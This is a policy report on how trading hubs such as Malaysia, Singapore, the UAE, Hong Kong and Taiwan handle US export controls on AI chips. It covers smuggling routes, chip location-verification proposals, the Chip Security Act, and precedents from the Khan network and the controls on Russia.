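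The clause is politically sensitive at home. MITI's *Frequently Asked Questions About the Malaysia–USA's Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* (2025) includes a question about whether it undermines Malaysia's sovereignty. On 19 November 2026 Wan Ahmad Fayhsal Wan Ahmad Kamal, an opposition MP, asked whether Malaysia would have to sanction China if the United States did. Malaysiakini's *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister* reports that the ministry had earlier said Malaysia would need to act only on matters of shared concern under a neighbouring clause on import restrictions.

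### The United Arab Emirates

On 14 July 2026 BIS published a rule that moved the UAE out of two groups of countries that Washington regards as proliferation risks and into a group of favoured partners. For many kinds of technology the UAE now ranks with European countries, South Korea and India. AI chips are an exception. Sending them to the UAE still requires a licence unless the final recipient and every end user are on an approved list. According to Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A* (2026), the list has three kinds of member:

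- UAE government agencies, but not state-owned companies.
- Eight American companies and their subsidiaries: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI.
- Emirati companies that BIS approves one by one. It approved G42, the country's main AI company, and Core42 in advance, but only for 270 days.

The advance approval expires around 10 April 2027. To keep their status, G42 and Core42 must become "U.S. companies" or apply for approval in the ordinary way by then. BIS promises to review applications within 30 days and will consider the applicant's compliance record. MGX, another Emirati company, is not on the list, but a favourable review policy applies to its suppliers' licence applications.

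An approved list suits a regulator with few inspectors, because BIS can examine a small number of large buyers in advance. The list's weakness is that purchasers and intermediate consignees don't have to be approved. An unknown trading company in Dubai could buy servers for G42 and take delivery of them before they reached G42. If it diverted them, the supplier would have needed a licence, but BIS would have had no application to examine beforehand.

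The UAE's published undertakings are vague. BIS cites the country's commitment to preventing the diversion and misuse of sensitive American technology and to implementing effective export controls. Mondaq's account of the rule mentions no inspection rights, serial-number reports or deadline for a new Emirati law. The UAE's more concrete contributions had little to do with export controls. It had carried out dozens of airstrikes against Iran in support of the American war and had promised to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States, according to Hindustan Times' *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran*. Emirati officials have also indicated that G42 plans to become an American company with mostly American owners, which would bring it within easier reach of US courts.

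The Biden administration had feared that chips sold to the UAE would leak to China, according to Semafor's *UAE wins access to US AI chips and other advanced technology*. Critics see a conflict of interest in the change in policy. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed al Nahyan, the UAE national security adviser, who controls G42, took part in a $500 million purchase of 49% of a Trump family cryptocurrency company in January 2025. The White House denies any conflict. Whatever the motive, other hubs can see that the UAE won better terms than Singapore without a comparable published record of chip prosecutions.

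### Hong Kong and Taiwan

Hong Kong is a separate customs territory with its own export law, the Import and Export Ordinance. It requires licences to export strategic goods and, unlike Singapore, to import them. Its list of these goods is based on the international groupings' lists. It does not enforce unilateral controls. After a superyacht linked to a Russian businessman under Western sanctions anchored in its harbour in October 2022, Chief Executive John Lee said that Hong Kong carried out UN sanctions but had no legal basis for acting on those of individual jurisdictions.

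Singapore's stated position is similar, but it also promises to punish deception, and its police have charged people for it. The United States, as A&O Shearman note, counts Hong Kong but not Singapore as part of China for the chip controls, so an exporter who names a buyer in Hong Kong faces the same presumption of denial for most advanced chips as one who names a buyer in Shenzhen. A smuggler therefore gains nothing by putting Hong Kong on an American end-user statement. That may be why Hong Kong tends to appear late in the known routes, as the place from which buyers pay or to which another hub forwards the goods.

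Hong Kong's government would gain little by enforcing the American rules. Washington no longer offers it a separate status from mainland China in return, and Beijing opposes the controls.

Taiwan both makes chips and serves as a transit point for them, and its prosecutors have had to pursue chip smuggling under laws other than its export controls. According to Holland & Knight, the November rule lets Taiwanese chip designers qualify as "authorized" customers of foundries but excludes Israeli designers of advanced chips unless BIS has already approved them. Taiwan probably receives this treatment more because of its importance to chip production than because of its enforcement record, since shutting out Taiwanese designers would disrupt the United States' own supply.

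### What a hub government weighs

Malaysia could gain or lose a lot by enforcing the controls. It approved RM123.5 billion of data centre and cloud investment in the first nine months of 2026, more than a third of all approved investment, compared with 0.4% for data centres in 2021. These projects need American chips, and bankers told The Straits Times in November that lenders had paused about half of the financing deals for new data centres until Washington clarified its rules. CIMB, a Malaysian bank, estimates that the restrictions would reduce economic growth by 0.19 percentage points in 2027 in its worst case, which combines a six-month disruption to data centres with a delay to a quarter of the capacity under construction.

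Industry estimates suggest that about half of Malaysia's 1.4 gigawatts of data centre capacity serves the Chinese market, so Malaysia would risk far more business by cutting off Chinese tenants than by stopping servers from leaving the country. If it stopped re-exports, it would lose some forwarding and warehousing business but would not harm honest data centre operators, who want to keep their servers. Hub governments are therefore likely to cooperate more readily on re-exports than on remote access, and Malaysia's only rule for AI chips so far concerns re-exports.

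China is also Malaysia's largest trading partner, with RM541.9 billion of trade in 2025, or 17.7% of the total. In May 2025 China's commerce ministry warned that anyone who helped enforce American guidance against Huawei's AI chips might be breaking China's law against foreign sanctions. In November 2025 the ministry told Malaysia that it had serious concerns about parts of Malaysia's new trade agreement with the United States.

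The Chinese embassy in Washington gave a broader warning in August 2026, after the United States accused Chinese exporters of avoiding tariffs through third countries. It said agreements on transshipped goods must not harm the interests of others, and that China would take "necessary measures" against deals made at its expense, according to ARY News' *US alleges China exporters of masterminding scam to evade US tariffs* (2026). The statement concerned tariffs, but a hub government that agreed to stop chips bound for China would have good reason to think the warning applied to it too.

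The threat of retaliation is vague, however, while the American restrictions are already in force. Even so, the November rule sets no standard for a country's controls, so a hub government can't tell how much a new law would help its companies. That gives it less reason to accept the cost and the arguments about sovereignty.

Reputation matters most to a government whose economy depends on being trusted. Foo Cexiang, a minister of state, told Singapore's parliament in September 2026 that the country would act decisively to protect its reputation as a reliable business hub. He cited a case from 14 August, when Singapore Customs charged a company and three people with falsely declaring the origin of bedding and other goods sent to the United States, apparently to avoid American duties (Singapore's Ministry of Trade and Industry's *Oral reply to PQ on preventing illegal transshipment and false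 country-of-origin declarations* (2026)). Singapore was not obliged to collect American tariffs, but it could prosecute because the traders had allegedly lied to its own officials.

### How routes shift

A hub that enforces alone may mainly move smuggling elsewhere. Suppose three hubs are identical except that the authorities catch 5% of diverted shipments in the first, 10% in the second and 20% in the third. Smugglers who know this all use the first, so the overall detection rate is 5%. If the first hub raises its rate to 25%, they move to the second, and the overall rate rises only to 10%.

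The table uses the break-even model to show how much this matters, with the earlier illustrative values of 150 for the resale price and 100 for the loss.

| Detection rates in the three hubs | Hub the smugglers use | Effective rate | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5%, 10%, 20% | First | 5% | 27.5 |
| 25%, 10%, 20% | Second | 10% | 15 |
| 25%, 25%, 20% | Third | 20% | −10 |
| 17%, 17%, 20% | First or second, if any | 17% | −2.5 |

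Raising the first hub alone to 25% cuts the smugglers' expected profit by almost half, but diversion remains profitable. In the last row, raising the two weakest hubs to 17% makes diversion unprofitable and takes 19 percentage points in all, one fewer than raising the first hub alone. This assumes that each extra point costs about the same everywhere, which is unlikely to be exactly true, but an outside funder would still usually do better to strengthen the weakest hubs than to concentrate on one.

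Differences between real hubs keep some of the traffic from moving. In the model, each percentage point of detection costs a smuggler 2.5 on average, because if caught he loses the resale price and pays the penalty. If forwarders and false papers cost 10 more in the second hub than in the first, he will stay in the first until its detection rate passes 14%. Moving also means setting up new companies, opening bank accounts and finding forwarders who ask no questions, and smugglers can only guess at detection rates from arrests and rumours.

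Smuggled orders are also easier to hide in a country with many data centres. Malaysia has 117 approved data centre projects, so an order for 100 servers there looks ordinary. The same order in a country with two small data centres would attract attention, and the chance of detection would rise as more smugglers arrived. Smuggling would then spread over several hubs instead of moving all at once.

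Washington can limit the shift by restricting neighbouring hubs together, as the November rule does in Southeast Asia. India, which C4ADS found on one smuggling route, seems to remain outside the general licence requirement because it belongs to a group of favoured countries that the rule exempts.

### The evidence that routes have moved

The evidence on AI chips is limited. Singapore police raided the Aperia companies in February 2025, and the largest diversions alleged in the Super Micro case took place that April and May, through Taiwan and another Southeast Asian country. This timing fits the model, but the Southeast Asian buyer had been ordering servers since 2024, so the raids cannot have created the route, though they might have increased traffic on it.

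The known cases also reflect where investigators looked more than where chips went. A better test would use the gap Epoch AI found between China's recorded server imports from Malaysia and Malaysia's recorded exports. If the July 2025 permit rule worked, the monthly gap should have shrunk afterwards, and if smugglers moved to Thailand, Vietnam or India, the gap for those countries should have widened. The test would have to allow for ordinary growth in the server trade.

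More data exist on goods rerouted to avoid tariffs. *The Great Transshipment Scam* (2026), by the White House Office of Trade and Manufacturing Policy, argues that Chinese exporters began sending goods through third countries after the United States raised tariffs on them in 2018. China's share of American imports then fell, while the combined share of more than 40 countries that the office considers risky rose. The office concedes that some of this shift came from companies moving production. Its five estimates of the yearly value of rerouted goods range from $40 billion to $303 billion, partly because they measure different things.

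This evidence shows that trade shifts to indirect routes when the direct route becomes expensive. The model predicts that smugglers will switch hubs when one becomes stricter, but the evidence doesn't show this. It also concerns tariff evaders, who misstate the origin of goods entering the United States, while chip smugglers misstate the destination of goods leaving it.

One of the methods could work for chips, though. The Commerce Department counted goods as transshipped only when the same product arrived from China and left for the United States from the same local area in the same quarter. It estimated that $67 billion of goods were transshipped through Mexico, India and Vietnam in 2025. Investigators could use a similar test to look for servers that enter Johor and leave for Hong Kong within three months. The method would miss any servers that smugglers declared as something else.

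The White House also sorts the countries into three tiers. Tier 1 has large, diversified economies, including Taiwan. Tier 2 has countries with large suspected volumes and close ties to Chinese supply chains, and Tier 3 has smaller economies with particular weak points. The new chip licence requirement, for which BIS named five countries in November, covers four of the six countries in Tier 2 (Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia and Thailand) but not Turkey or Vietnam. Singapore and the UAE are both in Tier 3, but BIS added a licence requirement for Singapore and eased its rules for the UAE. Hong Kong is on none of the lists.

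The ranking is therefore a poor guide to chip policy. It measures the risk of tariff evasion, while chip diversion depends on other factors, such as data centres that provide cover. The weaknesses listed for Tier 3 include limited customs capacity, which hardly describes Singapore. Elsewhere, the same report groups Singapore with places that have "advanced customs".

The table compares the hubs as of early December 2026. A dash means the official statements and legal summaries cited above don't cover the point.

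| Hub | Law that can reach AI chips | Known enforcement | Access for US inspectors | Current US treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Strategic Goods (Control) Act, which covers some servers; fraud law | Five people and six companies charged; no verdict | Joint inspection of Megaspeed in June 2025; offer to facilitate more | Licence needed, decided case by case; buyers with a US parent exempt |
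| Malaysia | Strategic Trade Act and the July 2025 directive, whose scope is disputed | Customs checks on re-exports; no charges announced over Speedmatrix | –; MITI makes its own visits | Same as Singapore |
| UAE | – | – | – | No licence for approved buyers; presumption of approval for others |
| Hong Kong | Import and Export Ordinance, for listed strategic goods | – | – | Treated as China; presumption of denial for most advanced chips |
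| Taiwan | Export controls not aligned with the US; forgery and breach of trust laws | 56 servers seized, nine people indicted | – | Not among the five licence countries; its chip designers can be authorised |

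## Locating chips without relying on the hub

Several proposals would let the United States, or a future international inspectorate, locate a chip even when the hub government, such as Malaysia's, does not know who imported it.

| Method | What it can show | Whose cooperation it needs abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Timing a signed reply from the chip | The chip is within a certain distance of a server | The operator, to keep the chip online |
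| Software reports from the operator | Which chips are running, and in what condition | The operator |
| Register of serial numbers | Which chips should be where | Resellers and later owners |
| Request to send in a named chip | The owner still has that chip | The owner |
| Cameras in the data centre | Nobody has moved the equipment | The operator |
| On-site count | The listed machines are there and work | The operator and the host government |

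### Timing a signed reply

Advanced AI chips contain a unique cryptographic key, which lets them sign a message in a way that other machines cannot imitate. In the timing method, a trusted computer at a known place, called a landmark server, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number and returns it. The server checks the signature and notes how long the exchange took. Nothing travels faster than light, so the time sets an upper limit on the distance:

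distance ≤ c × t / 2

Here t is the round-trip time and c is the speed of light, about 300 km per millisecond. If a chip replies to a Singapore server within 5 milliseconds, it is within 750 km of that server. The island of Hainan, the nearest large piece of Chinese territory, is about 1,970 km away, so the chip cannot be there or in mainland China. But it could be anywhere in Peninsular Malaysia, on the Indonesian island of Batam or in much of Sumatra.

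The method can rule out places but cannot pinpoint a chip. Erich Grunewald makes the same point in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, using the example of a chip meant for Malaysia. A slow reply does little to prove that a chip is far away, because signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light, seldom follow a straight line, and are delayed at every router. A round trip between Singapore and Kuala Lumpur takes at least 3.1 milliseconds over fibre, and could easily take more than five on a busy network.

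A 5-millisecond limit is stricter than Singapore needs. A reply within 13 milliseconds shows that a chip is not in China, and a chip in Shenzhen would take at least 17 milliseconds to reply, however good its connection. The limit would have to be much lower for hubs closer to China.

| Landmark server in | Distance to mainland China or Hainan | Slowest reply that rules China out |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | about 1,970 km | 13 ms |
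| Bangkok | about 830 km | 5.5 ms |
| Taipei | about 170 km | 1.1 ms |
| Hanoi | about 140 km | 0.9 ms |

The idea would be fairly cheap to implement. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a research group, judged timing the most promising approach to locating chips. Drawing on that paper, Avellar and Grunewald put the firmware at under $1 million and a network of landmark servers at $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, cites the same paper for a much lower figure of under $1 million over several years for a few dozen servers. Even the highest estimate is about the price of 44 of the H100 servers that Greg Lui allegedly ordered.

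### Hubs a short distance apart

Timing a chip's network responses is nearly useless for telling whether it is in Singapore or in Johor, about a kilometre away across the strait. Light in fibre travels 25 km and back in a quarter of a millisecond, and ordinary network delays vary by more than that.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act*, which argues for a US tracking law, gives a median location accuracy of about 60 miles (97 km) and says this is enough for near-perfect results at country level. That is plausible for most countries but not for Singapore, which is about 50 km across. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology puts the accuracy at about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026).

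If the operator in Johor trucked ten of its servers to Singapore without a licence, the chips would still pass the timing check. That hardly matters if the aim is only to keep chips out of China, but it matters a good deal if each state has its own allowance, as under the Diffusion Rule's national caps, because nobody could use timing to audit Singapore and Malaysia separately. A regulator could treat neighbouring hubs as one zone with a shared total, or put a landmark inside each approved data centre, which would mean installing and guarding equipment in the hub.

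Rajaraman and colleagues propose something close to that second option, with a radio built into the GPU's package and a private 5G cell at every approved site. Their concern is that, to avoid accusing honest operators, a verifier must accept the slowest normal reply, and each extra millisecond of slack could hide a chip about 100 km farther away by fibre. In their simulations, ordinary 5G had 39.28 milliseconds of slack, enough by their formula to hide a chip about 3,900 km away. A low-latency form of 5G cut this to 2.60 milliseconds, or 260 km, and the verifier rejected every reply relayed from 300 km.

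These results come from simulations of one device on an otherwise empty cell, so accuracy may be worse in a crowded data centre. Even 260 km is too imprecise for Hanoi or Taipei, unless the cell's operator can confirm which chips are connected to it. The proposal gives that job to a licensed carrier. The hub government normally issues the licence, so the most precise version of timing still relies on the hub.

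### Nvidia's location software

In December 2025, Nvidia announced an optional tool for managing data centres. Customers install it to track the temperature, power use and errors of a fleet of GPUs. The company stressed that its chips contain no tracking hardware or kill switches. The finished product, Fleet Intelligence, uses a small program on each server to send data to Nvidia's cloud service. The GPU also signs a measurement of its configuration, daily or on request, and Nvidia compares this with the expected values.

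Passing the signed check shows that a GPU is genuine and unaltered, but not where it is. The software uses server data and communication delays to determine location, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Nvidia offers the signed check only on its Blackwell chips and the newer Vera Rubin generation. The service can list the H100 and H200, which feature in several of the smuggling cases, in its inventory but cannot verify their identity. The hardware doesn't seem to be the obstacle, since Avellar and Grunewald report a successful but rudimentary prototype of timed location checks on the H100.

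On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would make Fleet Intelligence compulsory for "neoclouds" (companies whose business is renting out GPUs) outside the United States. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the tool covers more than 100,000 GPUs so far. Megaspeed's affiliates alone may have bought more than that, since the earlier rough estimate of 16,000 servers would mean about 130,000 GPUs. According to Voltgrid News, Nvidia did not give a start date, list the chip models or say what happens to operators who refuse.

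An operator can also disable or remove the program, because it runs on the operator's own machines. A larger gap is that the requirement covers cloud companies, while many buyers in the smuggling cases were dealers, forwarders or shell companies that never meant to run the servers.

The software could still expose such buyers indirectly. If Nvidia recorded selling 800 GPUs for a data centre in Johor and only 500 ever report, investigators would know to ask about the other 300. BIS could encourage reporting by making it a condition of licences. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at an American server supplier with an office in Malaysia, told Martin that his company would adopt the tool if that helped its customers get approval.

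### Registers, returned chips and cameras

Someone can notice that 300 GPUs are missing only if they know where the chips should be. Avellar and Grunewald propose that BIS keep a central register of serial numbers and owners. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) suggest a census of chips already sold, based on manufacturers' records. They expect it to cover most chips, because a fairly small number of multinational companies own them. The census would probably cover the big American cloud companies well, but it would be less complete for Southeast Asian resellers, whose customers are the ones in doubt.

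With a register, BIS could pick serial numbers at random and require the owners to send those chips to a nearby US embassy or consulate within 24 to 48 hours. Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting in Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia. They think the burden would be light because data centres already swap out faulty GPUs. In one American fleet of 1,056 GPUs, technicians replaced about 0.45% a year.

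The deadline is a weaker safeguard than it looks because a flight from Shenzhen to Kuala Lumpur takes only about four hours. The proposal partly addresses this by requiring an established courier, whose records would show where the parcel started. A chip from Singapore could reach Johor by road well within the limit, so returning chips is no better than timing at telling neighbouring countries apart.

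Cameras are cheaper than visits, and nuclear inspectors already use them in tamper-indicating housings. In a data centre, each camera could be placed in view of another, which would record any interference with it. Avellar and Grunewald worry most about AI-generated fake video. To guard against this, an auditor can direct staff around the building over live video and ask them to do things they could not have prepared for, such as opening a particular rack or holding up a code.

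An on-site count, as in BIS's post-shipment verification, is much stronger if inspectors also have the sampled chips sign a message. The replicas alleged in the Super Micro case might pass a label check, but they could not produce a signature.

### The Chip Security Act

A US bill, the Chip Security Act, would require some form of checking for advanced chips sent abroad. Its sponsors introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it by 42 votes to none in March 2026, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to include it in the annual defence bill. His was the last approval it needed from congressional leaders, people familiar with the talks told Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. As of early December, Congress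 had not published the defence bill's final text or voted on it, but it has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

The committee's version of the Chip Security Act gives the Commerce Department a year, rather than the original bill's 180 days, to require a "chip security mechanism" that can show whether someone has diverted a chip. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a critique by a blogger without legal training, points out that Commerce can choose the mechanism and that "periodic" audits would count. Rehman objects that smugglers could prepare for inspections on a predictable schedule. Under the committee's text, stronger mechanisms could take four years, two for a study and two more to impose them.

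How much the Act would reduce Washington's reliance on hubs depends on the mechanism chosen. BIS could use timed replies to check a chip in Johor remotely, but American inspectors would still need Malaysia's agreement to conduct on-site audits.

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said Nvidia's staff had told him privately that they could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster concedes that they put nothing in writing. Still, his account is more consistent than the association's statement with Nvidia's decision, two weeks later, to impose its own location tool on customers.

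The Act would not require chips to stop working in the wrong place. The CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, another advocate's account, quotes a clause under which the Act is not to be read as requiring a kill switch or geofencing. Rajaraman and colleagues go further, proposing a design in which a chip receives a short-lived permission to compute each time it passes a check, and stops when the permission expires.

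### What location checks miss

The bill covers chips exported, re-exported or transferred once the requirement is in force, so it would not apply to most chips already abroad unless they changed hands. Nvidia could add timing to many older chips with a firmware update, but the owner has to install it, and someone holding smuggled H100s in Shenzhen has no reason to.

Chips in a box or a warehouse cannot respond to a location check either, so a smuggler can divert servers before anyone installs them without triggering an alarm. A rule requiring every chip to report within a set time after delivery, for example 30 days, would shorten the period in which such a diversion goes undetected.

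A chip that stops responding may also simply have broken. At a failure rate of 0.45% a year, a fleet of 130,000 GPUs would have about 585 genuine failures, the equivalent of 73 servers worth roughly $20 million. A dishonest operator could report that many working GPUs as broken and sell them. To prevent this, Aarne and Petrie propose sending failed devices to a trusted facility for destruction.

A capable state that physically holds a chip may be able to tamper with it or fake its location, so location checks are likely to work better against commercial smugglers than against a government.

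Operators also have good reason to worry about privacy. Fleet Intelligence collects far more than location, including how heavily each GPU is used, and a competitor or foreign government could learn from that data. Nvidia has published the program's source code so that customers can see what it sends. A timing check alone gives the server little more than the chip's identity and response delay.

Distrust of American control is harder to fix through engineering. Aarne and Petrie expect suspicious states to doubt any security design made by one country alone, and suggest developing a shared design or having rival blocs build overlapping parts. A hub government may accept Nvidia's tool as a condition of buying chips but still reject Nvidia's readings as proof against one of its own companies.

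A chip's location also doesn't show who is using it. *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, published by Tech Policy Press, points out that a GPU in Singapore could be serving an American company or an intermediary with ties to China. A Johor data centre that rents every chip to Chinese customers would pass every test described here.

### What still needs the hub state

Suppose the 300 missing GPUs in Johor are real. On its own, the United States can refuse the buyer's next licence, put it on the Entity List, fine it or indict its directors. But someone still has to find out who took delivery, who paid and where the servers went, and the evidence is in company files, bank records and warehouses in Malaysia and Singapore. Avellar and Grunewald think it may be impractical to trace chips through foreign owners without formal cooperation between governments.

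If the operator refuses entry, only the Malaysian authorities can enter by force, and only they can seize servers that are still in the country. A location alert could make a seizure more likely by giving customs officers the serial numbers to look for, but only if BIS or Nvidia passes it on quickly.

A fraud prosecution in Singapore would also have to prove who lied to the supplier and when, while a reading from a landmark server could show only that a chip was missing. Prosecutors would need the supplier's files and probably a witness from Nvidia to explain the location data in court. After the dispute over Super Micro's records, they couldn't count on getting either unless the United States agreed in advance to share the evidence.

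## How earlier control regimes dealt with trading hubs

In an earlier export control case, much of the evidence was also in a trading hub. On 4 October 2003, officials in the Italian port of Taranto searched the BBC China, a German-owned ship, and seized five containers bound for Libya. The containers held parts for centrifuges, which enrich uranium for reactors or bombs. A Malaysian factory had made the parts, which Malaysia had no law against exporting, and a businessman based in Dubai had sent them on.

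### The Khan network in Dubai and Malaysia

The businessman, B. S. A. Tahir, worked with Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani nuclear scientist who supplied centrifuge technology to other states through a loose group of middlemen. The Malaysian police's *Press Release by Inspector General of Police* (2004) describes how the Libyan order worked. Tahir placed it with Scomi Precision Engineering (SCOPE), a factory near Kuala Lumpur with about 30 permanent staff, for about RM13 million. SCOPE bought 300 tonnes of aluminium from the Singapore subsidiary of a German metal dealer and machined it into parts. Between December 2002 and August 2003, it sent the parts to a trading company in Dubai in four shipments. Tahir arranged the onward shipment from Dubai, and the police found no SCOPE document that mentioned Libya.

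Each step of the trade looked ordinary where it took place. The aluminium was not a controlled item, and SCOPE's staff believed the parts were for the oil and gas industry. A Swiss consultant whom Tahir had placed in the factory took back his drawings as each component was finished and erased the copies on the factory's computers. Malaysia's nuclear experts could not say for certain from photographs that the seized parts belonged to a centrifuge.

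The paperwork did contain clues for someone who knew the centrifuge design, but a customs officer would have seen only a metal tube. The Institute for Science and International Security's *A Selection of Internal Bikar Metal Asia Invoices, Delivery Notices, and Facsimiles* includes a delivery note with the exact dimensions of an aluminium tube that SCOPE cut into two centrifuge casings.

The network had used Dubai before. Tahir told police that in 1994 or 1995 he had shipped two containers of used centrifuges from Pakistan to Iran through the city, for about $3 million in cash. President George W. Bush later called Tahir's Dubai computer company a "front" for the network, according to the Wisconsin Project's *Nukes 'R' Us*.

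The Malaysian police concluded that SCOPE had broken no law. Malaysia's nuclear licensing act did not cover such components, and the police argued that if the aluminium had been controlled, the German dealer should have reported the sale. Dawn's *Suspect in nuclear scandal arrested* reports that SCOPE belonged to a son of the prime minister, so the police's conclusion deserves some caution. The government had repeatedly said that Tahir was a free man, but it then detained him under the Internal Security Act, which allowed indefinite detention without trial. Singapore also relied on a general law in its server cases, although fraud charges at least lead to a trial.

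The UAE passed an export control law in 2007, and Malaysia passed its Strategic Trade Act in 2010. Both countries were under American pressure. In February 2007, BIS had proposed a special category for countries where diversion was a concern, and many people thought it was aimed at the UAE.

It is hard to show that either law reduced nuclear smuggling, because the network had collapsed before the laws existed. Libya gave up its weapons programme in December 2003 and Khan confessed two months later. The catch-all in Malaysia's law might not have covered SCOPE, because the company's managers apparently suspected nothing. The Act would more likely have covered Tahir, since it also regulates brokering. Its clearest benefit is that Malaysia already had a statute it could use to require permits for AI chips in 2025.

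Foreign governments also shared information faster than in the server cases. Five weeks after the search in Taranto, officers of the CIA and Britain's MI6 went to the Malaysian police with Tahir's name and the SCOPE logo from the crates. The prime minister ordered an investigation three days later, and the police published their findings within about three months. In the server cases, Singapore has been asking for Super Micro's help since July 2025. The CIA and MI6 had a strong incentive to share what they knew, because they needed the Malaysian police to question a suspect they could not reach themselves.

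### A duty on every state

The UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1540 in April 2004, two months after the Malaysian police report. The resolution requires every state to stop non-state groups from getting nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, the means of delivering them and related materials.

Paragraph 3(d) of the UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540 (2004)* requires every state to set up and maintain effective national controls on exports and transshipment, with laws that also cover transit and re-export. Each state must also check end users, punish violations, and control funds and services that help such trade, including finance and transport. The duty covers an item from production to its end user, according to *All About Operative Paragraph 3 (c) and (d)* (2024) by UNICRI, a UN research institute.

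The resolution covers more activities than Singapore's export law, which exempts companies that only finance or carry the goods. But it applies only to items related to weapons of mass destruction, so it does not require Singapore or Malaysia to stop a shipment of H100s to a chatbot company in Shenzhen.

The United States went to the Security Council because amending the treaties on nuclear and biological weapons risked long and politically complicated negotiations, according to *Appendix 11A* from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). The Council could bind all states with one vote of its 15 members. Other states objected to its acting as a "global legislator", and one complained that it had struggled to get a chance to speak and was then ignored, according to the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group.

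The speed came with a vague duty, because the resolution does not specify which goods a state must control. According to WTO guidance, neither the resolution nor the committee that oversees it requires a particular list, so each state may choose its own. Two states can therefore both claim to comply even if only one of them controls a given machine tool.

Oversight is also light. The resolution set up a committee for two years, and the Council has kept extending its mandate, most recently to November 2032, according to WorldECR's *Resolution 1540 renewal 'shows Security Council flexibility'* (2022). States report to the committee on their laws, and it reviews their progress and offers help. In 2022 it held seven meetings and took part in 29 outreach events. It cannot punish a state that does nothing, and a handful of states had not sent even a first report by the early 2020s.

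States have adopted export control laws at very different speeds. Singapore's Act was already in force when the Council voted. Kazakhstan and the UAE passed laws in 2007, and Malaysia, where a factory had helped to prompt the resolution, passed its law six years after the vote.

A good law doesn't guarantee that a country will control re-exports. Kazakhstan's report, published by the UN Security Council (2019), cites an act that covers re-export, transit, end users and transfers to third parties, which is about what paragraph 3(d) of Resolution 1540 requires. Kazakhstan had the legal powers to control re-exports, but it later became a common route for Western goods going to Russia. This did not break the resolution, since Russia is a state and most of the goods were not for weapons of mass destruction.

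### Controls on Russia since 2022

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the EU, the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and several other governments restricted exports of goods that Russia's arms industry needs. The first four agreed on a common list of high-priority items, which now has 50 product types in six groups. The highest-priority group consists of integrated circuits for precision-guided weapons. The other groups include network equipment, bearings and computer-controlled machine tools.

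The best public data come from the KSE Institute, a research centre in Kyiv. *Russian CHP Imports Tracker* (Risinger, Talalaievskyi and Hilgenstock, 2026) reports that the value of Russia's imports of listed goods fell by more than half for an extended period. The table combines these figures with later ones from *Russian CHP Imports Tracker* (Risinger and Hilgenstock, 2026) and *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/506* (Council of the European Union, 2026).

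| Flow of listed goods to Russia | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| China's share of the total | 25–30% before the war | 75–85% |
| Integrated circuits from the Netherlands | About $20 million a month in 2021 | Almost no direct trade |
| Electronic components and similar goods from India | $1–10 million a month in 2023 | $137 million in August 2024, $7 million in September |
| Bearings, optics and similar goods from Malaysia | $20 million in August 2024 | Under $1 million a month in most of 2025 |
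| All listed goods from Kyrgyzstan | Pre-war level | About 13 times that level in January–October 2025 |

These figures understate the trade. Russia stopped publishing detailed customs data, so the figures come from what other countries report selling to it. The UAE reports nothing at product level, so outsiders cannot check whether Western pressure on it worked. An earlier KSE investigation put the UAE's share of Russia's listed imports at about 5% in 2023. Thailand's reported sales reached a record $32 million in February 2025, the last month with published data.

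Large hubs are hard to assess even with good data. Hong Kong, Turkey and the UAE import so many listed goods for ordinary use that a consignment for Russia does not stand out in the total. The clearest sign of diversion is that Hong Kong replaced Western countries as the main source of two types of microchip. Risinger and Hilgenstock suspect that many of these are still Western chips, shipped by a longer route.

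Rerouting through Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan could replace at most about 15% of the EU's lost direct exports to Russia. *Russia's foreign trade in January-May 2025* (2025), a Russian economic bulletin, reports that EU exports of all goods to the three countries were 2.2 times their pre-sanctions level, at $6.8 billion for the five months. EU exports to Russia had fallen by a factor of 2.9, to $13.4 billion. Exports to the three countries therefore rose by about $3.7 billion, while exports to Russia fell by about $25 billion. This fits the KSE finding that there is little evidence of large-scale diversion through Russia's customs union, despite large percentage increases for individual countries.

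The controls also made goods more expensive. A Bank of Finland study, reported by The Moscow Times (2025), found that prices of export-controlled Chinese goods rose by 87% for Russian buyers between 2021 and 2024, against 9% for similar goods sold elsewhere. Some of the apparent growth in trade came only from higher prices. Russia spent 76% more on Chinese ball bearings in 2024 than in 2021 but received 13% fewer, according to Ukrinform's *China raises prices on military-related exports to Russia due to sanctions*, so the price per unit roughly doubled.

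Risinger and Hilgenstock estimate that the premium on listed Chinese goods was about 300% in 2025, so Russia paid about four times what China's other customers did. But Russia already paid more than others in 2021, and they make no claim about cause. Measured against world prices and across all suppliers, the premium was below 50% for most of the war.

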